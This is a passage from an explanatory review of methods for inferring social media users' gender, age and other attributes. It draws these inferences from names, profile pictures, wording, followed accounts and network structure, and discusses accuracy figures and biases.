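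Average scores can hide misgendering that is concentrated in particular groups, especially Chinese women. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Seboe, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) tested three commercial services on 11,999 runners from seven marathons. With unlabelled names counted as errors, the services had overall error rates between 4.8 and 8.7 percent, but did much worse on Asian nationalities. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found that two services disagreed 13.2 percent of the time for Persian names, compared with 3.5 percent for English names.

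### Adding the description and the picture

Other parts of the profile can help when the name does not. M3, the 2019 system from Wang's group, uses the full name, screen name, description and profile picture. It ignores posts, partly because a researcher sampling the live stream may see a user only once. Ignoring posts also helps studies that compare how women and men write. If such a study inferred gender from people's writing, the differences it found would partly result from how it had sorted them.

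One neural network processes the picture, and others process the three text fields character by character. Each character comes with a code for the account's language, so "Andrea" can count towards "male" in Italian and "female" in German. Wang and colleagues first trained the picture and text networks separately. They then removed the final layers and joined the networks through shared layers with three outputs: gender, age band, and whether the account belongs to an organisation. During part of the training they hid each input a quarter of the time, so the system learned to work without a picture or description.

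The main difficulty was finding labels in 32 languages. The group began with phrases such as "26 y/o dude" in five languages, and replaced the word that revealed the label with a placeholder so that the system could not rely on it. They then used pictures to extend the labels to other languages, since a face looks much the same whatever language its owner writes. They ran the picture network on about 37 million unlabelled profiles, and when it was at least 90 percent confident of the gender, they added the profile to the text network's training examples. The text network could then learn from names and descriptions in languages with hardly any labels. This procedure, called co-training, works because predictions from one kind of evidence can train a classifier that uses another. When Burger's group instead trained a classifier on its own guesses, its accuracy fell from 91.1 to 90.9 percent.

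Wang's group also translated descriptions word by word with bilingual dictionaries. This would often produce poor sentences, but many descriptions are only lists of nouns.

The multilingual test used 4,732 profiles. Scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, so that rare categories count as much as common ones:

| Version of M3 | Gender | Age band | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
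| Complete | 0.915 | 0.425 | 0.898 |
| Without the picture | 0.862 | 0.372 | 0.822 |
| Without the text | 0.837 | 0.359 | 0.892 |
| Without co-training and translation | 0.875 | 0.325 | 0.660 |
| Random guessing | 0.494 | 0.211 | 0.466 |

Gender is again easier to infer than age. The age score is about twice what random guessing achieves with four age bands. It ranged from 0.28 for Bosnian to 0.73 for Slovenian and Welsh, though with at most 200 profiles per language, some of that spread is chance. On a separate, mostly English test set, removing the text cut the gender score from 0.918 to 0.743, while removing the picture cut it only to 0.905, so pictures matter most for the languages the system processes least well.

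M3 was also better at identifying organisations. On the accounts McCorriston's group had collected, it recognised 80.7 percent of organisations and 98.6 percent of people. By Wang's figures, McCorriston's own classifier recognised 58.6 percent of the organisations and 98.2 percent of the people.

M3 can infer gender from a photograph with no visible face because it has learned, for instance, to associate some sports with men, but this will lead it to misclassify women who play those sports. On a standard set of face photographs, it recognised 99.0 percent of lighter-skinned women but 86.0 percent of darker-skinned women.

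The multilingual scores probably overstate M3's accuracy as well. Crowd workers labeled the profiles using the same four fields as M3, and a profile entered the test for an attribute only if at least two workers agreed. An account with a made-up name and a photograph of a mountain would often have been excluded. For the remaining profiles, the test measured whether M3's predictions matched the workers' impressions, which the account owners had no chance to correct.

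## Words and writing style

An account with an invented name and no photo of its owner may still have hundreds of posts, and their wording is evidence about their author. Researchers developed most of the classic methods for using this evidence between 2010 and 2016, before large language models.

### From posts to weights

A program first cuts the posts into n-grams, which are short runs of words or characters. Burger and colleagues used single words, pairs of neighbouring words, and every run of one to five characters. The invented post "so cute!" contains the words "so" and "cute", the pair "so cute", and character sequences such as "cut", "ute" and "te!". Character sequences capture some things that whole words miss, such as the "ooo" in stretched-out spellings like "soooo". They also work for languages like Chinese that put no spaces between words.

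A feature can record whether an n-gram occurs in a user's text, how many times it occurs, or what share of the user's words it makes up. Burger's group found that using counts instead of presence made no appreciable difference.

Winnow is one of many linear classifiers, which all add up weighted features:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the features, the w's are their weights, and b is a constant that gives the total its starting value. If positive weights stand for "female", the classifier answers "female" when the total is above zero and "male" when it is below. The classifiers differ mainly in how they calculate the weights.

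### A worked example

The simplest method is naive Bayes, which treats every n-gram as a separate piece of evidence. Burger and colleagues list the probability that a user who has used a particular n-gram is female. It is 0.856 for "<3" (a heart), 0.680 for "love" and 0.317 for "Googl", a fragment of "Google". Women made up 54.9 percent of users in the development set, so the probability before looking at any posts is 0.549.

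Suppose a user has written all three n-grams. Each n-gram's probability p is first converted to odds, p ÷ (1 − p). Dividing those odds by the starting odds gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the n-gram is among women as among men.

| Evidence | Probability of "female" | Odds | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549 | 1.217 | – |
| "<3" | 0.856 | 5.944 | 4.88 |
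| "love" | 0.680 | 2.125 | 1.75 |
| "Googl" | 0.317 | 0.464 | 0.38 |

Multiplying the starting odds by the three ratios gives 1.217 × 4.88 × 1.75 × 0.38, or just under 4, which is a probability of about 0.80 that the user is a woman. A full naive Bayes classifier would also include a factor for each n-gram the user has not written. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so naive Bayes is a linear classifier whose weights are the logarithms of the ratios.

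Dividing by the starting odds can change which gender a word suggests. Women were 50.6% of the users who wrote "http" but 54.9% of all users, so "http" is slight evidence that a user is male. Burger's group suspected that women posted just as many links but more often left off the "http://".

The probability of 0.80 is too high because the three n-grams are not independent. People who type hearts probably also write "love" more than others do, so the second clue partly repeats the first. Burger's list also includes "lov" (0.676) and "ove" (0.671) as separate features, and everyone who has written "love" has also written both fragments. Adding them raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.92, although they give no new information about the user.

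Whole words overlap too. Sap, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Developing Age and Gender Predictive Lexica over Social Media*, give the example that people who often mention "hair" are also more likely to mention "brushing", "style" and "cut". A classifier that sets its weights jointly can allow for such overlap, for example by giving "lov" very little weight when "love" already provides much the same information. Support vector machines (SVMs), which use the weights that separate two groups by the widest margin, set weights jointly, and so does the Winnow algorithm that Burger's group chose. Naive Bayes sets each weight separately, which is probably one reason it had the lowest accuracy in the group's first trial.

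Burger's list ranks n-grams by how much they reduce uncertainty about gender across all users. "Love" ranks above the heart, although the heart has a much higher likelihood ratio, because a rare n-gram does not help to classify the many people who never write it. Only five of the 1,000 highest-ranked n-grams were associated with men, and all five were fragments of "http" or "Google". The classifier must therefore have recognised many men largely by the absence of words that women use.

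### Hand-picked features

According to *A Machine Learning Approach to Twitter User Classification* (Pennacchiotti and Popescu, 2011), Rao and three co-authors were the first to infer gender from Twitter text, in 2010. They also tried to predict age, regional origin and political orientation. For gender, they used 500 English-speaking users, whom they found through targeted searches and labelled by hand.

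One study compared n-grams (single words and word pairs) with "sociolinguistic" features, a list of language habits the researchers drew up themselves, including emoticons, ellipses and internet abbreviations. The researchers trained an SVM on each set, then stacked the classifiers by training a final SVM to combine their outputs. N-grams alone were 68.7 percent accurate, and adding the sociolinguistic features raised this to 72.3 percent. The sociolinguistic features alone did about as well as the combination.

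A gain of 3.6 percentage points is 18 people in 500, so it is weak evidence that hand-picked features are better in general. With so few users, a program is unlikely to learn the right weights for thousands of separate words, while a short list of sensible features gives it much less to learn. Burger and colleagues trained on almost 147,000 users and did better with n-grams alone than Rao's group did, although the two groups studied different people.

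Drawing up a new list for every attribute is also slow. Pennacchiotti and Popescu had a program choose the words instead. For each group, it divided the number of times the group used a word by the number of times all the groups used it, then kept the 200 highest-scoring words. If Democrats in a sample wrote a word 80 times and Republicans 20 times (invented figures), its score for Democrats would be 0.8. The score doesn't account for how many people used the word, so one person who uses it often can put it on the list. A group that writes more will also get higher scores for ordinary words.

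### Letting the data choose the words

Psychologists had long used fixed word lists. The best known, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), sorts common words into categories such as family and occupation. *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) compares LIWC with an "open-vocabulary" approach, in which researchers do not decide beforehand which words matter.

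The group studied 15.4 million Facebook status updates by about 75,000 volunteers, who had each written at least 1,000 words and stated their age and gender. They collected every word and every phrase of up to three words, then dropped those used by fewer than 1 percent of people. To exclude words that were together only by chance, they kept only phrases with a high PMI, the measure that Bergsma's group applied to first names. That left 24,530 words and phrases. They also used a program to group words that tended to occur in the same messages into 2,000 topics, one of which was the days of the week.

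Next they tested each feature separately for a correlation with gender, adjusting for age. Testing thousands of features will produce some strong-looking correlations by chance, so they divided their significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20,000 features, a correlation counted as significant only if the probability of it arising by chance was below 0.001 ÷ 20,000, or one in 20 million.

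Expressions associated with women included "excited", "love you" and hearts, while those associated with men included "xbox" and swear words. "My wife" and "my girlfriend" were strong signs of a male writer. "Husband" and "boyfriend" were stronger signs of a female writer than "my husband" and "my boyfriend", because women put a greater variety of words before them. A fixed list of family words would have missed this difference.

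Schwartz's group compared the approaches as predictors by training SVMs on data from three-quarters of the volunteers and testing them on the rest. About 62 percent of the volunteers were women.

| Features | Gender accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| LIWC categories | 78.4 |
| Automatic topics | 87.5 |
| Words and phrases | 91.4 |
| Words, phrases and topics | 91.9 |
| All of these and LIWC | 91.9 |

Once the classifier had the open vocabulary, the LIWC categories added nothing. But this depends on having a lot of data. When Schwartz and colleagues repeated the correlation tests on smaller random samples, using a more lenient threshold, they found 13,152 significant features with 50,000 people, 1,489 with 5,000, seven with 500 and none with 50. Hardly any single word would therefore reach significance in a sample the size of Rao's. Schwartz's group accepts that a fixed word list can be better for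 a small sample.

Small samples may also explain some contradictory findings. An earlier study of 100 teenage bloggers found that boys used more emoticons than girls, but most larger studies, including this one, found the opposite.

### A word list anyone can apply

The Facebook posts were private, so other researchers could not retrain the classifier. Sap and colleagues, an overlapping group, published the weights instead, as a lexicon in which every word has a number. A user's score is

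score = w₀ + Σ [ w(word) × (times the user wrote the word ÷ total words the user wrote) ]

where w₀ is the intercept, the constant that the simpler formula called b, and Σ means adding up over all the words in the lexicon. For gender, a score of zero or more means "female". For age, the score is a number of years.

Suppose "cute" has a weight of 150, "xbox" has a weight of −200 and the intercept is −0.15 (all invented numbers). Someone who wrote "cute" four times and "xbox" twice in 2,000 words would score −0.15 + 150 × 0.002 − 200 × 0.001 = −0.05, which means "male". Without the intercept, the score would be +0.10 and the answer would change to "female". Leaving out the intercept is an easy mistake to make because people often apply word lists by just adding up the weights.

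The group trained the gender lexicon on 72,874 Facebook users, 14,006 bloggers and 10,000 Twitter users. They used an SVM with a penalty on large weights, which sets many of them to zero and so shortens the word list. On 1,000 other Facebook users, the combined lexicon was 91.9 percent accurate for gender, and the age lexicon was wrong by 3.42 years on average. The method uses only single words, and adding phrases to the Facebook version raised its gender accuracy only slightly, from 91.7 to 92.7 percent.

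The combined lexicon predicted gender with 90.0 percent accuracy for 1,000 English-speaking users from Burger's Twitter data, which is further evidence that tweets alone can reveal gender about as well as names do.

The lexica are still free to download from the *Lexica* page of WWBP, the research group that made them. Anyone can open the file and see which words raised or lowered a score, which is much harder with a neural network.

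### What people write about and how they write

Some features reflect topic and others reflect style. In Burger's list, "hair" is a topic word, while "ooo" and emoticons are style features. The usual style features are small grammatical words, parts of speech, punctuation, capital letters and sentence length. Schwartz and colleagues found that articles such as "the" and "a" were a strong sign of a male writer. In *GronUP*, Busger op Vollenbroek, Carlotto and colleagues (2016) measured what share of a person's emoticons had noses, because earlier research had found that younger Americans prefer ":)" to ":-)".

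The distinction between topic and style matters because topics depend on circumstances. A classifier that relies on topics may label a woman as male if she tweets mainly about her work as a football reporter, then as female if she changes jobs. Punctuation and grammar should change less, and people are less likely to notice them in their own writing.

Style alone seems to reveal much less about gender than words do. Busger op Vollenbroek's group tested its features separately on tweets by 384 Dutch users, half of them women. Word and character n-grams were 73 percent accurate and parts of speech 63 percent. Emoticons, sentence length, punctuation and grammatical correctness each scored between 50 and 55 percent, close to guessing. N-grams capture style as well as topic, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their advantage comes from topic.

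Neither kind of feature describes women or men in general. *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* (2012) found groups of mostly female or mostly male users whose language contradicted the overall averages for their gender.

### Short histories and borrowed words

Predictions are much less accurate when there is little text to analyze. Sap and colleagues applied their gender lexicon to smaller and smaller samples of messages from the Facebook test users, who had written about 205 each. Accuracy was 90.1 percent with 100 messages per user, 79.6 percent with 20, 63.5 percent with five and 55.4 percent with one. Since 61.7 percent of these users were women, always guessing "female" would have been more accurate than applying the lexicon to one message.

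The formula is part of the problem because it depends on each word's share of the text. In a 20-word message, a single "cute" makes up 5 percent of the text, far more than it would for anyone in the training data over 1,000 words or more, so it dominates the prediction. Burger and colleagues avoided this by training a separate classifier on three million individual tweets, each labelled with its author's gender. It beat the baseline of always answering "female" by almost 13 points. A classifier for new accounts should therefore learn from short histories as well.

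A long history can also mislead if other people wrote much of the text in it. If a man reposts a joke that begins "my husband", a phrase-based classifier could easily label him female. Rangel, Rosso and colleagues (2014), in *Overview of the 2nd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2014*, dealt with this problem by manually removing authors who mostly reused text, such as teenagers sharing poetry or homework.

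Researchers using Twitter data usually deleted or replaced retweet markers, links and mentions of other users. But if they delete "RT" and keep the retweeted text, another person's words look like the user's own. It is better to exclude retweets from the word counts and use them as a separate kind of evidence. Pennacchiotti and Popescu used features for how often users retweeted and whom. Unmarked quotations, copied jokes and song lyrics are harder to detect.

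### Old slang

Schwartz and colleagues argue that open-vocabulary methods adapt well to changing language because they consider whatever words people use, but this requires retraining the models. The Facebook posts behind both their study and Sap's lexica date from January 2009 to October 2011, so a downloaded list has no weights for words that became common later.

Old words can also acquire new meanings or older users. In 2011 Pennacchiotti and Popescu listed "dude" and "lmao" as typical of younger people. A 20-year-old who wrote "lmao" then was about 35 in 2026. If that person still uses it, anyone relying on the 2011 list would mistake it for a sign of youth. Software changes could also remove a clue. The "http" clue in Burger's data depended on whether people typed the prefix, so it would disappear if the platform began adding it automatically.

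Sap's results contain a hint of this problem. The table shows how accurately each lexicon predicted gender on each kind of text:

| Lexicon trained on | Facebook (%) | Blogs (%) | Twitter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 91.7 | 77.4 | 85.6 |
| Blogs | 83.8 | 82.4 | 83.4 |
| Twitter | 81.6 | 76.3 | 88.9 |
| All three | 91.9 | 82.0 | 90.0 |
| None (always "female") | 61.7 | 50.8 | 51.8 |

The Facebook lexicon lost over 14 points on blogs, mostly because blogs were harder for every lexicon. It scored 5.0 points below the lexicon trained on blogs, and on Twitter it scored 3.3 points below the Twitter lexicon. The larger gap on blogs may come partly from changes in language, since the blogs dated from 2004, at least four years before the Facebook posts. Blogging is also a different kind of writing, and these figures cannot separate the two explanations.

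Classifiers trained on all three sources did almost as well on each source as classifiers trained on that source alone. Combining the sources is the most practical solution for anyone who does not know what kind of text they will need to classify.

### Other platforms

PAN, a series of competitions in text analysis, tested many more systems on how well they transfer from one platform to another. Teams submitted software, and the organisers ran it on authors the teams had not seen. In each set reported below, half of the authors were women, so guessing gender would be right 50 percent of the time.

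In 2014, ten teams trained and tested on the same kinds of text. The best English gender scores were 73.4 percent on Twitter, 72.6 on hotel reviews, 68.0 on blogs and 54.2 on posts from other social media. A team that simply counted words had the top score on both tweets and reviews. In 2016 the organisers gave 22 teams only tweets to learn from and tested them on other kinds of text, as Rangel, Rosso and colleagues (2016), in *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016*, describe. The best scores in the two years were:

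| Test texts | Gender, trained on same kind (%) | Gender, trained on tweets (%) | Age band, trained on same kind (%) | Age band, trained on tweets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English blogs | 68.0 | 75.6 | 46.2 | 59.0 |
| English social media | 54.2 | 55.8 | 36.5 | 38.8 |
| Spanish blogs | 58.9 | 73.2 | 48.2 | 51.8 |
| Spanish social media | 68.4 | 70.3 | 48.9 | 35.9 |

Training on a different platform appears to have lowered scores only for age on Spanish social media. English social media scored badly in both years, so its low scores are due more to those texts than to the change of platform.

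More training data and chance may explain part of the improvement on blogs. The 2014 teams had only 147 English bloggers to train on, while the 2016 teams had 428 Twitter users with up to 1,000 tweets each. The organisers found both groups through public LinkedIn profiles, so the Twitter users were probably similar to the bloggers. The English blog test had just 78 authors, so the rise from 68.0 to 75.6 percent amounts to six more authors classified correctly. The best 2016 result was also picked from 22 entries instead of ten, which tends to raise the top score by luck alone.

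Following one system across the tests gives a clearer picture. Busger op Vollenbroek and colleagues came first overall in 2016 with a linear SVM. They had left out features that would work only on Twitter, and replaced links and numbers with placeholders. For some style features they also measured each user against the average for the same kind of text. A blogger whose sentences are long by Twitter's standards may write short ones for a blogger. Their gender scores were:

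| Language | Held-out tweets (%) | Blogs (%) | Other social media (%) | Reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.7 | 64.1 | 55.8 | – |
| Spanish | 70.9 | 71.4 | 53.1 | – |
| Dutch | 72.1 | – | – | 49.6 |

The Dutch result is the most worrying. The test had 500 authors, too many for chance to explain the fall from 72.1 percent to the level of guessing. The best of the other teams scored 61.8 percent on the same reviews, and most scored below the organisers' random baseline, which happened to reach 53.0 percent. The hotel reviews of 2014 suggest that reviews do contain evidence of gender. But the systems had apparently learned clues from tweets that were missing from these reviews by Dutch students, and a high score on held-out tweets did not reveal the problem.

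### Other languages

A classifier trained on English words has no weights for Spanish ones, so researchers normally need new labelled users for each language. The useful clues may also differ. Someone writing "I am tired" in Spanish has to choose between "cansada" (feminine) and "cansado" (masculine), so the ending shows the writer's gender, which the English sentence does not.

In 2014, Rangel and colleagues used only the 1,000 most common three-character sequences as a baseline. It identified gender with 65.6 percent accuracy on Spanish social media, beating all but one of the teams, but with 50.7 percent accuracy on English social media. Spanish gender endings may explain the gap. Sequences such as "ada" and "ado" can capture these endings without any knowledge of grammar, although they would also turn up in many words that have nothing to do with the writer.

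## Friends, followers and followed accounts

Many users write too little for a word-based classifier to work well. *Inferring User Political Preferences from Streaming Communications* (Volkova, Coppersmith and Van Durme, 2014) cites an estimate that 85.3 percent of Twitter users posted less than once a day. But users who never post still follow other accounts, and their choice of accounts is also evidence of their age, gender and occupation.

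Facebook friendships require both people to agree, but Twitter links are one-way, so a user can follow a celebrity who doesn't know them. Researchers still tend to call every account a user follows a "friend". They generally call the accounts a user has links with "neighbours".

### Voting among friends

Homophily is the tendency of people to connect with others who share an attribute. Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, measure it with the homophily index. For women, the index is

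h = women's links to other women ÷ all of women's links

An index of 0.55 means that 55 percent of women's links lead to other women. This is a slight preference for women if half of the people in the network are women, but if 70 percent are, women link to each other less often than they would by chance.

The simplest way to use homophily is a majority vote. A program counts how many of a user's labelled friends are in each category and picks the most common one. If seven of a user's ten labelled friends are under 25, the program predicts "under 25" with a score of 70 percent. If a user has no labelled friends, the program uses the base rate.

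Voting among a user's connections predicts some attributes much better than others. *Who Follows Whom?* (Quintana-Mathé, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.1 million Twitter accounts matched to US voter records. Taking age and sex from these records avoids the bias of measuring homophily with predicted labels. Two people of the same age were about three times as likely to be linked as two people 20 years apart, and about eight times as likely as two people 40 years apart. After adjusting for how many links each sex sends and receives, two people of the same sex were only 1.36 times as likely to be linked as a woman and a man.

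Among users who followed at least ten others in the data, guessing that a user is the same sex as most of the people they follow would be right for 83 percent of men but only 50 percent of women. Men have more followers than women on Twitter, so they also make up a large share of the accounts that women follow.

One half is a poor cut-off for inferring a user's gender from the share of women among the accounts they follow. *Inferring gender of a Twitter user using celebrities it follows* (Ludu, 2014) quotes an earlier study in which women made up 44 percent of the accounts that women followed and 35 percent of those that men followed. By these figures, a user whose followed accounts are 42 percent women is probably a woman, but a majority vote would classify the user as male.

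### Features taken from neighbours

A vote among neighbours requires their labels, which researchers often lack. In *Homophily and Latent Attribute Inference*, Al Zamal, Liu and Ruths (2012) instead used the neighbours' posts and profiles to predict gender, age and political affiliation. They compared four sets of features: the user's alone, the neighbours' alone, the average of the two, and the two joined.

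Suppose a user writes "lol" in 2 percent of her tweets, and the accounts she follows use it in 6 percent of theirs on average (invented figures). The user-only classifier receives 2 percent, and the neighbour-only classifier receives 6 percent. The averaged version receives a single number between the two. The joined version receives both as separate features, which preserves the difference between the user and her neighbours but doubles the number of weights to learn.

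Adding data from users' neighbours significantly improved accuracy for age and political affiliation, which connected users are more likely to share. The group reports no such improvement for gender. Ludu reports a final accuracy of 80.02 percent for gender.

The neighbours' features alone gave better predictions than the user's own. One possible reason is that neighbours supply far more text. Volkova and colleagues report that users in the political data set had an average of 925 tweets each. These users followed an average of 6,155 accounts, with an average of 642 tweets per account, which comes to almost four million tweets for each user.

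Volkova and colleagues found that 200 tweets from each of ten neighbours predicted political preference better than 2,000 tweets from the user, so volume is probably not the whole explanation. This held when the neighbours were accounts the user followed, retweeted or mentioned. In a sample of 270 users who had stated their party in their profiles but were less politically active, accuracy was 57 percent from the users' own tweets and 67 percent from those of accounts they mentioned. People who seldom write about politics may still mention accounts that write mostly about it. Volkova's group also found that accuracy kept rising as they added neighbours, up to the ten they tried, which contradicts a claim by Al Zamal's group about neighbourhood size.

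Collecting 200 tweets from each of ten neighbours takes 2,000 post reads per user, so a researcher could process at most 1,500 users a month under X's monthly pay-per-use cap of 3 million post reads.

In the review by Cesare and colleagues, age studies that used only posts had an average accuracy of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for those that added profile or network data. But the two groups of studies covered different users and age bands. Al Zamal's comparison is better evidence of whether neighbours' data helps, because it tested a classifier with and without that data on the same users.

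### Links and groups on four sites

Knowing who a user's friends are can help predict an attribute such as gender, even when knowing the friends' own gender does not. Zheleva and Getoor (2009) showed this in *To Join or Not to Join* with data from four sites. They treated a random half of the profiles as private and tried to infer one attribute of those users from the public profiles, the links and the groups that people had joined.

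The first method is the friend vote. The second, collective classification, first labels each private user from friends with public profiles, then repeats the process with those guesses included. The second round can label a user whose friends are all private, but it can also spread wrong guesses.

The third method turns the network into a table called an adjacency matrix. Each user has a row, with a 1 in the column of every friend and a 0 everywhere else. On a site with 1,598 users, each user has 1,598 yes-or-no features, and a support vector machine learns a weight for each one. If most public friends of a student called Emma are women, the feature "is a friend of Emma" gets a weight towards "female". Emma's own gender doesn't affect this weight and can stay hidden.

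Groups can serve as features in the same way. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Method | Flickr, country | Facebook, gender | Facebook, politics | Dogster, breed type | BibSonomy, spammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 27.7 | 50.0 | 56.5 | 28.6 | 92.2 |
| Friend vote | 28.4 | 50.2 | 57.6 | – | – |
| Collective classification | 28.6 | 50.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Adjacency rows | 56.5 | 68.6 | 58.1 | – | – |
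| Groups | 63.5 | 73.4 | 45.2 | 65.5 | 94.0 |
| Adjacency rows and groups | 64.8 | 72.5 | 57.8 | – | – |

The friend vote was almost useless for predicting country on Flickr and gender on Facebook. On Flickr, a photo-sharing site, only 23.5 percent of links joined people from the same country, and the vote assigned most users to the United States. On Facebook, 49.9 percent of links joined students of the same gender, almost exactly what chance would produce in a college with equal numbers of women and men. Collective classification could not help, because it only spread the results of the same vote further.

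Using each user's row of the adjacency matrix, which records their friends, worked much better on the same links and predicted gender with 68.6 percent accuracy. Using groups instead raised accuracy to 73.4 percent, and adding links to the groups did not improve it significantly. But the Facebook data did not include real groups, so Zheleva and Getoor treated everyone who listed the same favourite book, film or music as a group. The result is therefore evidence that first-year students' tastes reveal their gender.

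On Dogster, a social network where owners wrote profiles for their dogs, using group memberships raised the accuracy of predicting breed type from 28.6 to 65.5 percent. On BibSonomy, a bookmarking site where tags were used in place of groups, accuracy rose by less than two points because nearly all the labelled users were spammers, so guessing "spammer" every time was already accurate.

Membership in many groups does not help predict the attribute, so Zheleva and Getoor tried removing groups with mixed membership. They measured the mixture by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of members with each value of the attribute. Entropy is 0 if every member comes from one country, about 0.47 if 90 percent come from one country and 10 percent from another, and 1 if members are split evenly between two countries. One informative Flickr group was called "::PONX::", the title of a Mexican magazine.

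Keeping only groups with an entropy of at most 0.5 and a minimum share of public profiles raised accuracy on Flickr to 83.6 percent, but only 51 percent of the private users belonged to any of these groups. The score therefore covers only people who had joined a group with a strong national character, whose country is easier to predict than that of other users.

### Monophily and friends of friends

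Altenburger and Ugander explain how links can reveal gender without homophily. Some people have mostly female friends and others mostly male friends, whatever their own gender. They call this monophily, or "love of one".

They studied Facebook networks from September 2005 at 97 US colleges, leaving out three whose students were nearly all women. Homophily was weak, with indices close to each gender's share of the students. But in every network, individuals varied more in their share of same-gender friends than they would have by chance. The monophily index, φ, measures this extra variation:

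variance of individual preferences = φ × h × (1 − h)

If φ is zero, all women have the same preference for female friends, and any differences in their share of female friends come from chance. At Amherst College, which had 1,015 women and 1,017 men in the data, φ was 0.04 for both genders. The homophily index was 0.55 for women and 0.51 for men, so women made up 55 percent of women's friends and 49 percent of men's. Individual preferences within each gender had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

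With that much overlap, counting a student's friends cannot work well. If the preferences follow a bell curve, the best cut-off would classify only about 62 percent of Amherst students correctly, no matter how many friends they had.

The same variation makes a two-step vote possible. Suppose Ana, whose gender is hidden, has four friends:

| Ana's friend | Friend's gender | Friend's other labelled friends | Women among them |
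|---|---|---|---|
| Beth | Female | 15 | 12 |
| Carl | Male | 15 | 12 |
| Dora | Female | 10 | 4 |
| Erik | Male | 10 | 4 |
| Total | Two of each | 50 | 32 |

A vote among Ana's four friends is tied. The two-step vote counts their friends instead. Of the 50 counted, 32 are women, so the score for "female" is 64 percent. A person who is a friend of both Beth and Carl counts twice, because Ana is connected to that person through each of them. Beth and Carl mostly befriend women, so being their friend is evidence that Ana is a woman. Dora and Erik befriend more men than women, but their preference is weaker and they have fewer friends.

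A simple model shows why the accounts that a user's followers follow can help predict the user's gender, even without homophily. Take a network with one-way links and equal numbers of women and men. Half of the users of each gender choose women for 80 percent of their links, and the other half choose women for 20 percent. Neither gender prefers its own, so a woman's followers are on average half women. But 80 percent of her followers favour women. A random account followed by one of her followers therefore belongs to a woman with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. For a man's followers, the probability is 0.32.

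Altenburger and Ugander ran a similar test on simulated networks. The friend vote had no predictive power in networks with monophily but no homophily, while the two-step vote did well. Both worked when there was homophily but no monophily. In the real college networks, the two-step vote considerably outperformed the friend vote, and the two-step vote did better at colleges with more monophily.

Classifiers that use adjacency rows as features count as two-step methods, because they learn what a link to Beth predicts from Beth's other friends. This probably explains why adjacency rows worked on Zheleva and Getoor's Facebook data when the friend vote failed.

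The college networks were unusual in that they consisted mainly of people of college age, and the researchers removed everyone who had not stated a gender. They found similar results in high schools, where students named their friends and the links ran one way. That makes the finding more relevant to Twitter, where links also run one way, although naming a classmate is very different from following a singer.

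### Followed celebrities

Famous accounts make convenient features because many users follow the same ones and facts about celebrities are easy to find. Ludu started with the 265 users from Al Zamal's gender data whose accounts were still accessible. Together they followed 108,619 accounts, of which 5,546 had more than 10,000 followers or a verification badge. Ludu collected the celebrities' ages, genders and fields from public sources, and determined gender by counting words such as "he" and "she" on their Wikipedia pages.

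The celebrities' gender predicted the user's gender with 71.6 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for their fields, such as sport or music, and 56.1 percent for their ages. Using all three together was less accurate than using gender alone, at 66.8 percent, probably because 265 users are too few to learn weights for so many features.

Adding the celebrities each user followed to a classifier that used word categories and tweeting habits raised its accuracy from 82.3 to 85.7 percent, or nine more people classified correctly. Ludu compares this result with Al Zamal's 80.02 percent, but almost a third of the original 384 users were missing by the time of Ludu's study, so the two classifiers were tested on somewhat different sets of users.

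*Probabilistic Inference of Twitter Users' Age based on What They Follow* (2016) infers users' ages by estimating how likely people of each age are to follow each popular account.

### Learning from website audiences

In *Predicting Twitter User Demographics using Distant Supervision from Website Traffic Data* (2016), Culotta, Ravi and Cutler trained a system without labelling individual users. They used estimates published by the company Quantcast of the age, gender, income and other attributes of websites' visitors, and assumed that a website's Twitter followers resemble its visitors.

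The group found Twitter accounts for 1,066 websites and sampled 300 followers of each. For every follower, they collected up to 5,000 other accounts the person followed. They then calculated the share of each website's sampled followers who followed each of those accounts. For example, if the site Lifehacker had two sampled followers, and both followed account C but only one followed account D, Lifehacker's value would be 1 for C and 0.5 for D.

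These values were the inputs to a regression that predicted each website's audience, for example the percentage of men. With 46,649 accounts as features and only 1,066 websites, an ordinary regression could fit the training data perfectly and still fail on new websites. Culotta and colleagues therefore used the elastic net, which chooses the weights w that minimise

average squared error + λ₁ Σ|w| + λ₂ Σw²

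The first penalty sets many weights to zero, so most accounts don't affect the predictions. The second stops any weight from becoming very large. λ₁ and λ₂ control the penalties' strength. With only the second penalty, the average correlation between predicted and actual audience percentages on unseen websites was 0.62. With both, it was 0.72, and a version that selected the same accounts for related categories, such as the six age bands, reached 0.73. Words from the followers' tweets gave a slightly higher correlation of 0.79, with improvements particularly for age and income.

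Many of the accounts with the largest weights fit common stereotypes. Sports reporters and ESPN predicted a male audience, while Oprah Winfrey and Martha Stewart predicted a female one. Video game companies predicted an audience aged 18 to 24. Four news outlets were among the five strongest predictors for both ages 45 to 54 and people over 64. Such accounts are probably better for distinguishing older people from younger ones than for distinguishing between older age groups.

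Some weights reflect geography. For example, following Bill Gates's account predicted an Asian audience, and Culotta and colleagues attribute this partly to California's large Asian American population and strong technology sector.

To classify an individual, the system adds up the rescaled weights of the accounts that the person follows and chooses the category with the highest total. The group tested this on gender, ethnicity and political preference. For gender, the F1 scores were:

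| Evidence | Trained on website audiences | Trained on labelled users |
|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Words | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The system trained on website audiences did better on all three, but the system it was compared with was trained on fewer than 615 labelled users. Adding followed accounts to the words in users' tweets barely improved the predictions, but there were as many as 3,200 tweets per user. Followed accounts would help more for someone who had written only ten tweets. The group did not test age predictions on individuals, so its age results apply only to audiences.

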